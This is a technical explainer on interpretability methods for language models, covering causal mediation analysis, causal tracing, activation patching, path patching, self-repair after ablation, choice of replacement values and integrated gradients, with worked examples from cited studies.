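For the natural direct effect, every patient gets the drug but takes the amount of aspirin they would have taken without the drug. For the natural indirect effect, nobody gets the drug, but every patient takes the amount of aspirin they would have taken with the drug. The word "natural" distinguishes these from effects measured with every patient on the same aspirin dose, chosen by the experimenter. Robins and Greenland had already defined the natural direct effect in 1992 under the name "pure direct effect", as *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) recounts.

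To apply the definitions to a network, let $x^*$ be the prompt "The capital of Italy is", $x$ the prompt "The capital of France is", $Z$ the activation of one neuron, and $Y$ the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome".

| Effect | What the researcher does |
|---|---|
| Total | Runs the model on both prompts and subtracts the Italy result from the France result |
| Natural direct | Runs the France prompt with the neuron held at its activation from the Italy prompt, and subtracts the Italy result |
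| Natural indirect | Runs the Italy prompt with the neuron set to its activation from the France prompt, and subtracts the Italy result |

All three are effects of changing the prompt, but much of the interpretability literature uses the same terms for effects of changing the neuron. The prompt's indirect effect through a neuron equals the neuron's total effect, because every later component can respond to the new activation. The neuron's direct effect is the part that reaches the output when all later components are held at their old values.

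The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear systems, but not in general. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The treatment cures this patient, so the total effect is 1. The drug without aspirin does nothing, so the natural direct effect is 0. If aspirin without the drug also does nothing, the natural indirect effect is 0 as well. The relation that always holds uses the direct effect of the reverse change:

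$$\text{TE}(x^* \to x) = \text{NIE}(x^* \to x) - \text{NDE}(x \to x^*)$$

If we take the drug away from the treated patient but leave the aspirin, the patient is no longer cured. This direct effect is −1, and subtracting it from the indirect effect of 0 gives the total effect of 1. Neurons that work only in combination create the same difficulty.

### Why a network is easier to study than a patient

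Measuring a natural direct effect in a clinical trial would require giving each patient the drug together with the aspirin that the same patient takes without it. Researchers would have to observe the same person both treated and untreated, which two randomized groups do not allow. They instead infer the effect from data, using assumptions. *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016) lists four. Three require that the measured background variables account for all confounding between treatment and outcome, mediator and outcome, and treatment and mediator. The other requires that, given the background variables, a person's outcome under one treatment is independent of the value the same person's mediator would have taken under the other treatment.

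Mediation analysis on a network needs none of these assumptions, because a researcher can run the same weights on the same prompt repeatedly and copy any activation from one run into another. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) made this point in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, which brought the method to language models. They could compute what would have happened in the same case under a different intervention, which statisticians have to estimate. They still had to average over a sample of prompts, so any general conclusion depends on which prompts they chose. A run that combines the Italy prompt with an activation from the France prompt may also be one that the model would never produce by itself.

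### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in five versions of GPT-2, with 82 million to 1.5 billion parameters. In their example, the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4% after "The nurse said that", a ratio of 0.14. When they replace "nurse" with "man", the probabilities become 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. They express effects as proportional changes in this ratio, so the total effect is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.

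They built 2,873 such prompts from 17 templates and 169 professions. To measure the indirect effect through one neuron, they left "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron at that word to its activation for "man". (Their neurons are coordinates of a layer's output vector, not the hidden units of a feed-forward block.)

For attention heads, they used prompts such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she" and compared the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming". They intervened by giving a head the attention weights it would have had if the prompt had ended in "he", while the vectors it read still came from the original prompt.

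The effects were concentrated in a few components. In GPT-2 small, changing 10 of the 144 heads had as large an effect as changing all of them, and the first six heads selected were in layers 4 and 5. Changing about 4% of neurons matched the effect of changing every neuron, and 57% of those neurons were in the word embeddings or the first layer. The neuron result is less informative than it sounds, because replacing the whole embedding of "nurse" with that of "man" amounts to changing the prompt. Many of the remaining heads and neurons reduced the effect, so a small group could match the total even though the others also had effects. The same kind of cancellation complicated the sums of static scores.

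Vig and colleagues also conclude that neurons amplify one another. Changing all neurons at once in GPT-2 small had an effect of 112.3, while the effects of changing them one at a time summed to only 4.0. But much of this gap comes from measuring bias as a ratio of probabilities, which grows exponentially with the difference in logits. If two neurons each add 1 to the logit difference between "he" and "she", either one alone has an effect of $e - 1$, or 1.7, and together they have an effect of $e^2 - 1$, or 6.4, even if neither influences the other. On this scale, an effect of 112.3 corresponds to a shift of about 4.7 logits. On the prompts used for attention heads, the total effects were at most about 1, a range where the ratio is closer to linear, and the heads' separate effects added up to within about 11% of their joint effect.

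### Causal tracing: adding noise to the subject and restoring one state

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, applied mediation analysis to facts. Their method, causal tracing, uses three kinds of run. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle", they are:

1. A clean run, which records the residual stream at every token and layer.
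2. A corrupted run, which adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle") and lets the model continue. The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary token embeddings. Without a readable subject, the model usually loses the answer.
3. A restoration run, which starts with the same noise but puts back the clean vector at one token and one layer. Everything after that point responds freely.

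If $P$, $P_*$ and $P_{*,h}$ are the probabilities of "Seattle" in the clean run, the corrupted run and the run that restores state $h$, then

$$\text{TE} = P - P_*, \qquad \text{IE}(h) = P_{*,h} - P_*$$

In Pearl's terms, the corrupted prompt is the reference, and IE is the natural indirect effect of repairing the subject, as transmitted through $h$.

Meng and colleagues ran this on 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers, completed correctly. The noise lowered the answer's average probability from 27.0% to about 8.5%, an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. They then restored states at each token and layer. The table gives the largest average effects, with layers numbered from 0.

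| What they restored | Where | Average indirect effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream at layer 15 | Last token of the subject | 8.7 |
| Ten feed-forward outputs, around layer 17 | Last token of the subject | 6.6 |
| Ten attention outputs | Last token of the subject | 1.6 |
| Ten attention outputs, around layer 32 | Last token of the prompt | about 8.0 |

The model computes its prediction from the last token, so strong effects there in late layers are expected. The new finding was the early site, at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, where restoring one vector recovered nearly half of the total effect. Measuring the log-probability increase could not have revealed this site, because that method decodes the residual stream only at the last position.

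The feed-forward figure comes from restoring ten consecutive layers together, because restoring the output of any single feed-forward or attention block generally had a negligible effect. The experiment therefore narrows the decisive computation only to a broad band of layers, and does not measure the effects of individual neurons within it. Some cases also differ from the averages. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", the first word of the name.

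A restored vector at layer 15 contains what all the earlier layers wrote, so its effect could have come from attention as well as from feed-forward blocks. To separate the two, Meng and colleagues repeated the experiment while holding the feed-forward outputs at the subject token at their values from the corrupted run. A state restored at that token could then affect the answer only through other routes. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Doing the same with the attention outputs produced no such difference between lower and higher layers. The information about the subject apparently has to pass through the middle feed-forward blocks, after which the answer no longer depends much on feed-forward computation at that token.

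Meng and colleagues hypothesize from this that middle feed-forward layers recall properties of the subject and that attention later copies them to the last token. The pattern was similar in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion), although attention in the first layers seemed to play a larger role in these models. The traces support a claim about retrieval. Meng and colleagues tested storage separately by editing weights.

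The restored activations can also come from another model. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) copied feed-forward activations from language models into the vision-language models built on them, to find which layers would restore factual recall. Early layers restored the most recall, and copying a wider range of layers restored less.

### Activation patching in two directions

Causal tracing is one version of activation patching, which copies activations from a source run into a destination run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) generally recommends taking the activations from a second real prompt instead of using noise or zeros, because the researcher can then control what differs between the runs. For example, if the clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in", patching from "The Louvre is in" finds components that respond to the landmark, whereas patching from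 an Italian translation finds those that respond to the language and may not affect factual recall.

The direction of copying also matters. Restoring a clean activation in a corrupted run, or denoising, tests whether the activation is sufficient to bring back the behaviour. Putting a corrupted activation into a clean run, or noising, tests whether the clean activation is necessary to maintain it. Writing $c$ for the clean prompt and $k$ for the corrupted one, the two measurements are

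$$\text{gain from restoring} = Y_{k,Z_c} - Y_k, \qquad \text{loss from corrupting} = Y_c - Y_{c,Z_k}$$

The gain is Pearl's natural indirect effect of changing the prompt from $k$ to $c$. The loss is the total effect minus the natural direct effect of the same change. The two are equal in a linear system, but a transformer is not linear. Heimersheim and Nanda use two logic gates to show how much the gain and loss can differ. Suppose a component C produces the right answer from two earlier components, A and B.

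| | Restore A in the corrupted run | Corrupt A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | No change, since B is still corrupted | The answer is lost |
| C needs only one of A and B | The answer returns | No change, since B is still clean |

Pearl's patient recovers only with both the drug and aspirin, so the recovery works like an AND gate. OR gates resemble redundant attention heads, or self-repair, where later components make up for a damaged one. A researcher who patches in only one direction would miss A in one of these two circuits.

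Sufficiency also has a weaker meaning here than in ordinary speech. For example, an attention head might copy "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron might respond to the combination by promoting "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone brings back the answer, because its clean activation already reflects the information the head copied. A component can therefore pass this test because it comes late in the computation, as the final residual stream always does.

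van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, found a large difference between the two directions in practice. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a question with either a relevant or an irrelevant document and studied whether it would add a citation after its answer. Corrupting one attention head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the citation behaviour, but restoring any single head typically recovered only 10% to 30%. When they instead amplified a whole group of helpful components by 20%, the model added more than 90% of the citations it had previously missed. This is what one would expect if citing requires several conditions at once.

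### The normalized logit difference

To compare effects across prompts, van Dort and Heuss used a score based on the difference between two logits, in their case those of the opening bracket of a citation and the full stop:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A score of 0 means that the output matches the corrupted run, and 1 means that it matches the clean run. Suppose "Paris" leads "Rome" by 6 logits after the France prompt and trails by 4 after the Italy prompt. If a patch into the Italy run leaves "Paris" ahead by 1, the score is (1 + 4)/(6 + 4), or 0.5. For a patch into the clean run, the score starts at 1, and its drop below 1 measures the damage. Scores can also be negative or exceed 1.

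Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit differences to probabilities because components add their outputs to the residual stream. A component that always writes the same vector therefore changes the logit difference by roughly the same amount, whatever else is in the stream. The change in probability depends on the starting logits, as it did with the static scores. Causal tracing uses probabilities, so its averages give more weight to prompts on which a small change in the logits produces a large change in probability.

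The logit difference can rise for the wrong reason. In the Italy run, "Rome" starts with a high logit, and a patch that merely damages the model will tend to lower it, which looks like a partial recovery of "Paris". Looking at the two logits separately shows when this has happened. Van Dort and Heuss acknowledge a related ambiguity in their results, where they couldn't always tell whether a component promoted the citation or suppressed the full stop.

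### Path patching

Ordinary patching lets a changed activation affect everything downstream. If corrupting head A changes the output, A may act only through a later head B, or it may write to the output directly while B strengthens or weakens the signal. The result could be the same in both cases. Path patching distinguishes these cases by changing only what one component receives from another.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) used it to study how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". After recording activations on this prompt and on a corrupted one, the procedure continues in two runs:

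1. Run the original prompt with head A's activation from the corrupted prompt, while holding every other head at its original activation. Record what B would now compute.
2. Run the original prompt again with A intact, give B the recorded activation, and let later components respond. The change in logit difference measures the importance of the path from A to B.

If the receiver is the final residual stream instead of B, the result is A's direct effect on the logits. This effect still includes routes through the feed-forward blocks, because the procedure recomputes those blocks in the first of the two runs, so it is broader than a direct effect measured with all later components fixed. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) generalizes the technique to arbitrary sets of paths.

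Pearl defined path-specific effects for any causal system, but showed that the conditions for inferring them from data are much stricter than for direct and indirect effects. In one of his examples, which has only four variables, the effect cannot be inferred from data even when there are no hidden common causes. In a neural network, researchers can measure path-specific effects with a few extra runs. The severed version of causal tracing measures the effect of a restored state through paths that avoid the feed-forward blocks, which is also a path-specific effect.

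### What a patching result proves

If copying a neuron's activation from the Italy prompt into the France prompt lowers the score of "Paris", then the output on the France prompt depends on whether the neuron has its original activation or the copied one. This result is exact for that pair of prompts, but a different replacement activation or another pair of prompts could give a different result.

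The comparison also determines which components patching can find. Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching between prompts about Angela Merkel and Joe Biden finds components that distinguish the two leaders, but misses any that respond equally to both, such as those that make the answer a country. For the same reason, patching could miss the 18 value neurons that Yu and Ananiadou found on most of Llama-7B's prompts about capitals. If such a neuron has the same activation for France and Italy, swapping the activations does nothing, even though setting the neuron to zero might lower the probability of "Paris".

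*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects to describing patched components as "the mechanism" for a behaviour, as researchers often do. It argues that changing the output by intervening on a set of components shows only that the set is one sufficient means of changing it. Other sets might work just as well, and the model might have produced the same output without this one. The paper recommends patching in both directions as a practical step towards showing that the components are also necessary. Even then, they are necessary only given how the rest of the model responds.

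### Interventions on single neurons

Testing every neuron takes a lot of compute because each substitution requires a forward pass, as the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) discusses. Even with enough compute, if restoring a whole feed-forward block in GPT-2 XL usually has a negligible effect, most of its neurons will have effects too small to interpret.

Researchers therefore tend to choose candidates first, using a score that takes less compute. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) ranks neurons by a gradient estimate and then patches the top 0.1% as a group. Like the ablations of neurons with high static scores, this can't reveal important neurons that the ranking missed.

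*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) intervenes on single feed-forward neurons for factual recall. It looks for neurons that respond consistently to the mention of one person or thing across different prompts, and many of the top candidates are in early layers. It then multiplies the activation of one candidate at a time by a negative number. For 131 of 200 candidates, this made the model lose facts about the neuron's entity in particular, without breaking down in general. One such neuron, for Barack Obama, is in layer 2. In the reverse test, activating a single neuron where the prompt had only a placeholder for the name often let the model recall facts about the entity.

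These neurons behave more like query neurons than stores of individual facts, because one neuron affects many facts about the same entity. The paper describes them as part of the access path. But reversing an activation is a stronger intervention than removing it, so the 131 cases don't show that the model would have failed if the neuron had been inactive instead.

Experiments on small groups of neurons show how much the choice of replacement activations matters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) uses two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* whose intermediate answer is Simba and whose final answer is Scar. For each question, it selects the 12 neurons that most reduce the correct answer's lead when their activations are replaced with those from a simpler question, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" Patching all 12 changed the answer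 on 10 of 11 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, while patching 12 random neurons never did. Patching the selected neurons also raised the logit of "Simba", which suggests that they carry information about him. However, patching in activations from an unrelated two-step question also removed most of the correct answer's lead, so part of the effect was general disruption.

A similar experiment failed to transfer capitals between prompts. *Darkness Visible* (2026) took the 20 neurons that a gradient method had ranked highest and copied their activations between prompts about different countries. The source country's capital did not appear in any of the five pairs tested. Five pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, but a high rank evidently didn't guarantee that copying the neurons' activations would transfer the fact.

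## How backup components and replacement values change an intervention's result

Replacing an activation may barely change the output even if the model uses that component, because later layers compute their outputs from the altered residual stream and may make up for the loss. A large effect isn't clear evidence that the model relies on the component, since the replacement value itself may cause some of the damage.

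### Later layers make up for an ablated one

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues measured this compensation, known as self-repair, in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). They used a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. For each attention and feed-forward layer, they computed two effects on the logit of the model's top answer. The direct effect was the layer's direct logit attribution at the last position. To measure the total effect, they replaced the layer's output at that position with its value from another prompt and let all later layers respond. They repeated this with 15 different prompts.

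For most prompts and layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than the layer's direct effect, even though ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers that rely on it. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute substantially more to the answer. McGrath and colleagues call this the Hydra effect. Some later feed-forward layers had been lowering the answer's logit, which they call erasure, and these lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, ablating a layer that directly adds 2 to the logit would lower it by only 0.6.

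If another layer takes over after the ablation, the ablated layer did supply part of the answer, and the total effect understates its contribution. If later layers were already erasing part of what the ablated layer wrote, the small total effect is a fair measure of what reached the output.

Erasure seems to be common even without an intervention. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Gemma, a layer's vector tended to point partly opposite to the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two vectors have the same length, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. The correction depends on the strength of the earlier layer's output, so ablating that layer should remove some of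 the correction too. The pattern is absent from GPT-2, so it can't explain self-repair there.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied single attention heads on ordinary text instead of whole layers on factual prompts. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5), or 0.3.

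"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" found self-repair after removing many of the later heads in several model families, but the repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. For the same head, later components sometimes restored almost nothing and sometimes restored more than the head had contributed, so that removing a helpful head improved the prediction. Because of this variation, one can't correct an ablation result by assuming a fixed rate of repair.

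### Repair through normalization

Some self-repair occurred even when no attention or feed-forward layer came after the ablated head. The cause is the final normalization, whose scale $S$ is proportional to the length of the residual stream. If ablating a head changes the scale to $S'$, and no later layer responds, the logit changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

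where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect at the original scale. A head that points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream makes the stream longer. Removing it shortens the stream, and the normalization then enlarges everything that remains.

Even a small change in scale can matter. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The change in normalization offsets more than half of the head's contribution, even though no other component has compensated for its loss.

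Rushing and Nanda put the share due to normalization at around 30%, but they describe this as a share of the self-repair in one place and of the head's direct effect in another. They cap the individual percentages at 0 and 100 before averaging, and advise treating the figure as a rough indication.

Feed-forward neurons account for some of the rest. When the researchers ablated a late head in Llama-7B, the single most responsive neuron in the last layer made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Most of these neurons had been suppressing the answer and did so less after the ablation. The neurons that compensated also varied between prompts. In a similar test on a smaller model, no neuron was among the top ten for more than 16% of tokens, so there was no fixed set of backup neurons to disable beforehand.

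### Why single ablations miss redundant components

Ablating one of two interchangeable heads changes nothing, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's OR gate, so a ranking by total effect puts both at the bottom. Only ablating both together reveals their effect. The difference between this joint effect and the sum of the separate effects measures the interaction between the heads. Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that scores for individual components leave out these interactions, and that the computation needed to measure them all grows with the square of the number of components.

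GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, few enough to test them all, but Llama-7B's feed-forward neurons form about 62 billion. Testing pairs also isn't enough if three components can each supply the answer. Researchers therefore have to choose which groups to test, for example by including every neuron whose direct effect favors the answer, however small its total effect. They also need control groups of the same size, since removing more components does more general damage.

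Rushing and Nanda are less worried about searches for circuits, which only have to separate important components from unimportant ones. A few components usually matter far more than the others, so even a large proportional error may leave them ranked highest. But where repair is complete, or varies a lot between components, a search can still miss a component the model normally uses.

### What the replacement value adds

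The value that replaces an activation can itself impair the model's performance. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion, which removes information about the prompt, from spoofing, which inserts misleading information. A spoofed model may treat "France" as "Italy", or it may receive a combination of signals that no real text produces and respond incoherently. Researchers who want to know how much a component's information matters are trying to measure only the effect of deletion.

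| Replacement | What the effect measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The loss when the component writes nothing | A head or layer may never output zero, and the change in the stream's length affects normalization |
| Mean over many prompts | The loss when the component no longer varies between prompts | The average of several distinct patterns may resemble none of them |
| Activation from a random prompt | The loss when the component responds to unrelated text | It brings in information that conflicts with the rest of the prompt |
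| Activation from a matched prompt | The effect of the difference between two prompts | It misses whatever the component does on both |
| Original activation plus Gaussian noise | The loss when the activation is harder to read | Some information survives, and the result may be unlike anything seen in training |
| Learned constant | The smallest loss possible with any fixed value | The constant can preserve what all the test prompts have in common |

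A single ReLU neuron outputs zero whenever its input is negative, so zero is a less unusual value for it. But real text may never produce that zero together with the other neurons' activations.

The learned constant is Li and Janson's own method, optimal ablation. It replaces a component's activation with

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; E_X\big[\mathcal{L}(M(X;a),\,M(X))\big]$$

where $M(X)$ is the intact model's output on prompt $X$, $M(X;a)$ is its output with the activation fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two are. No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can have a lower average loss. A random replacement amounts to an average over many constants, and none of these is better than the best one.

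Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using sentences that the model must complete with a name, like the John and Mary example used for path patching. For the median head or feed-forward block, the loss from optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss from replacing its activation with zeros, 17.7% of the loss from using a random prompt's activation, and 33.0% of the loss from using the mean. The learned constant contains no more information about the individual prompt than these alternatives, so they attribute the extra loss from the alternatives to spoofing. On this account, nearly nine-tenths of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation is an effect of inserting zeros.

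The choice of replacement also affects how good a known circuit looks. One circuit that researchers had identified by hand looked poor when Li and Janson replaced everything outside a circuit with means or with activations from other prompts, because their search found smaller circuits with 84–85% lower loss. With learned constants, it looked close to optimal, since the best circuit of the same size had only 29% lower loss.

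But the smallest possible loss can understate a neuron's importance. If a neuron has the same activation on every test prompt, the best constant to replace it with is that activation, so optimal ablation measures its importance as zero even if all the answers depend on it. Patching between matched prompts has the same problem.

### How noise and metrics changed the map of factual recall

The causal tracing result that pointed to middle feed-forward layers relied on corrupting the subject with Gaussian noise. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested the effect of replacing the subject with another real one instead, such as "The Colosseum" in place of "The Eiffel Tower". They built 145 matched pairs of factual prompts and restored the outputs of five consecutive feed-forward layers at a time in GPT-2 XL, at the subject's last token.

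The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but this peak was no longer prominent when the subject was replaced instead. Across the window sizes tested, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. This may be because middle layers do something useful for both landmarks, such as recognizing that the phrase names a landmark. Noise would disrupt this step, so restoring the layers would help. The Colosseum prompt would leave the step intact, so restoring them would help less.

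Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise also disrupts the model in ways unrelated to the missing information. Their evidence comes from the name-completion task, where certain heads in GPT-2 small copy the name they attend to. On clean prompts, these heads put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. Adding noise to the repeated name split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Zhang and Nanda then restored the earlier heads that normally direct this attention. The normalized logit difference, where 1 is full recovery, returned to 1.04 after a token replacement but reached only 0.49 after noise.

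The output metric changed which token positions seemed important. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects over all layers and divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the middle subject tokens:

| Corruption | Ratio measured by probability | Ratio measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Another subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

For the same model and task, the last subject token is far ahead in one cell and behind in another. Using probability as the metric can also hide components that suppress the answer. If the corrupted run gives the answer a probability of only 0.03, a patch can lower it by at most 0.03. This is why the probability metric missed one of the two known suppressing heads in the name task.

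Restoring several layers together sharpened the peak further. In the original setting, which used noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, windows of three, five and ten layers gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the summed effects of restoring each layer alone. The layers in a window may compute something jointly, or restoring them together may block corrupted information from flowing between them.

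Zhang and Nanda recommend matched prompts and logit differences where possible. They don't conclude that the noise results are false, though token replacement gave sharper results on some arithmetic tasks. Li and Janson tried a third option in GPT-2 XL, replacing the subject's embeddings with a learned constant. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with at most 20.2% for any window of five attention layers under noise. A higher peak was to be expected, because they had trained the constant to maximize recovery. The results for windows centered on layers 15 to 23 are more informative, because these recovered only 1.7% on average, compared with 7.0% under noise, despite the same training.

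Together, these experiments weaken the case for a sharply defined site in the middle feed-forward layers but support the view that late attention at the last token is important.

### A patch that works through a dormant pathway

Researchers also patch single directions within a layer's activations, since a feature may be spread over many neurons. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can change the output as intended by activating a pathway that is normally inactive.

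Their smallest example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output. Its three hidden units have the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output weights are $(0, 2, 1)$. The first unit is disconnected from the output, the second is always zero, and the third does the copying. Suppose we patch from an input of 5 into a run with an input of 1, along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 0×3 + 2×2 + 1×1, or 5. This is the output the network would give for an input of 5, even though the patch leaves the third unit unchanged. The first unit differs between the two inputs, and the patch adds part of that difference to the second unit, which is zero in any unpatched run.

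Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They used gradient descent to search feed-forward layer 8 for the direction whose patch would best reverse the order of the two names in the model's computation. Patching along this direction removed 46.7% of the correct name's logit lead, but patching the entire layer increased the lead by 8%. When they patched only the part of the direction that the layer's output weights can transmit, the effect fell to 13.5%. They ran the same search in the residual stream, where patching along the direction they found removed 140.7% of the lead and patching only its transmissible part removed 127.5%.

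In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues object to calling this an illusion. They apply the same test to the small network's third unit, which everyone agrees does the copying. Part of that unit's direction is also cancelled by the output weights. Patching the remaining part from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 gives an output of 1.8, a fifth of the full change, so the test would reject the correct answer too. They also regard the GPT-2 result as a failed search, because the patch switched the model's prediction in at most 4.2% of cases, although GPT-2 solves the original task 91.6% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components share the signal, so a component that shifts half of the logit lead matters even if it rarely changes the prediction alone.

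The reply's criticism of the test holds, because the test can't by itself separate faithful directions from spurious ones. Its argument about layer 8 is less convincing. Replacing all of layer 8 does not transfer the position of the names, so a strong effect from one direction inside it is poor evidence that the layer normally carries this information.

The same problem could affect single neurons. If two neurons normally cancel each other, patching only one of them produces an effect that never occurs in an ordinary run. One more run, with the whole layer patched, would reveal the discrepancy.

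### More than one explanation can fit

Knowing everything about the three-unit network still doesn't settle which hidden direction is the real one. Makelov and colleagues note that after rotating the hidden layer, the supposedly illusory direction takes over the role of the third unit. Wu and colleagues similarly give two accounts of how the network copies its input. In a transformer's feed-forward layer, the nonlinearity gives a reason to prefer single neurons, but redundancy causes the same difficulty because two different circuits can each be sufficient on their own.

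In practice, different methods select different circuits. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, applied two gradient-based estimates of patching effects to five models and six tasks. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. For the same task, the two methods' circuits had an average overlap of 0.23 for circuits of heads and feed-forward blocks, and 0.16 for circuits of neurons. When one of the methods was applied to two different tasks, its circuits of heads and blocks had an overlap of 0.56, so the choice of method affected the result more than the choice of task.

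Ablating these circuits of heads and blocks usually did more damage than ablating random sets of the same size and composition. But with the method whose circuits overlapped heavily, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Circuits of neurons were more specific to their tasks but much less stable. Neurons that recurred in the circuits for at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4% of any one example's circuit.

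This is only indirect evidence that explanations aren't unique, because one of the two methods may be wrong. Results from a single method can also be unstable. Zhang and Wang cite work by Méloux and colleagues showing that the results of attribution patching, a gradient estimate, change with the prompts and settings.

### What better experiments can repair

Some of these problems have practical remedies. Matched prompts avoid the strange inputs that noise creates, although some behaviors have no natural matched prompt. Holding the final normalization scale fixed removes one source of apparent repair. Repeating an experiment with several replacement values shows whether its conclusion depends on which one is used. Li and Subramani, for example, reached the same conclusions with means as with zeros. Ablating suspected backups together can reveal redundancy that single ablations miss.

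No replacement value, not even an activation from a real prompt, guarantees that the altered network is in a state it could reach without the intervention. Researchers also cannot test every possible group of components, so failing to find a backup does not prove that there isn't one.

What counts as "important" also depends on the question being asked, so better measurements alone can't settle it. If a head supplies the answer in every normal run but another head replaces it perfectly after an ablation, the first head correctly measures as having a large direct effect and a total effect of zero. The direct effect helps explain how the model produced "Paris", while the total effect helps predict whether the model would still produce it without that head.

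## Integrated gradients and the search for knowledge neurons

The simplest way to rank neurons by gradients is to take the derivative of the answer's score with respect to each neuron's activation and multiply it by the activation. In a linear model, this product is a coefficient times the value of its variable, which is what the variable adds to the output. In a neural network, gradient times activation estimates how much the score would fall if the activation were set to zero, assuming the gradient stays constant between the activation's current value and zero.

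### Saturation

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a function of one variable to show how this assumption can fail:

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

Suppose that $x$ is a neuron's activation and $f(x)$ is the answer's score, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays at 1 for larger $x$. If the activation is currently 2, setting it to zero would lower the score from 1 to 0. But the slope at 2 is zero, so gradient times activation is also zero.

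The softmax saturates in the same way, so the probability of "Paris" had a derivative near zero with respect to the neuron that produced its entire 8-point logit lead. Gradient times activation is therefore least reliable on the facts to which the model assigns the highest probability.

### Averaging the slope along a path

Integrated gradients avoids the problem by measuring the slope at many points instead of one. The researcher chooses a baseline $x'$, which should represent the absence of any signal, and moves in a straight line from there to the actual input $x$. If $\alpha$ is the fraction of the way travelled, the chain rule gives the rate at which the output $F$ changes:

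$$\frac{d}{d\alpha} F(x' + \alpha(x - x')) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}$$

Integrating from $\alpha = 0$ to $\alpha = 1$ turns the left side into $F(x) - F(x')$, the total change in output. The right side becomes a sum with one term per input, and that term is the input's score:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

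The scores therefore add up to the total change, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In the saturated example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives the correct score of 1.

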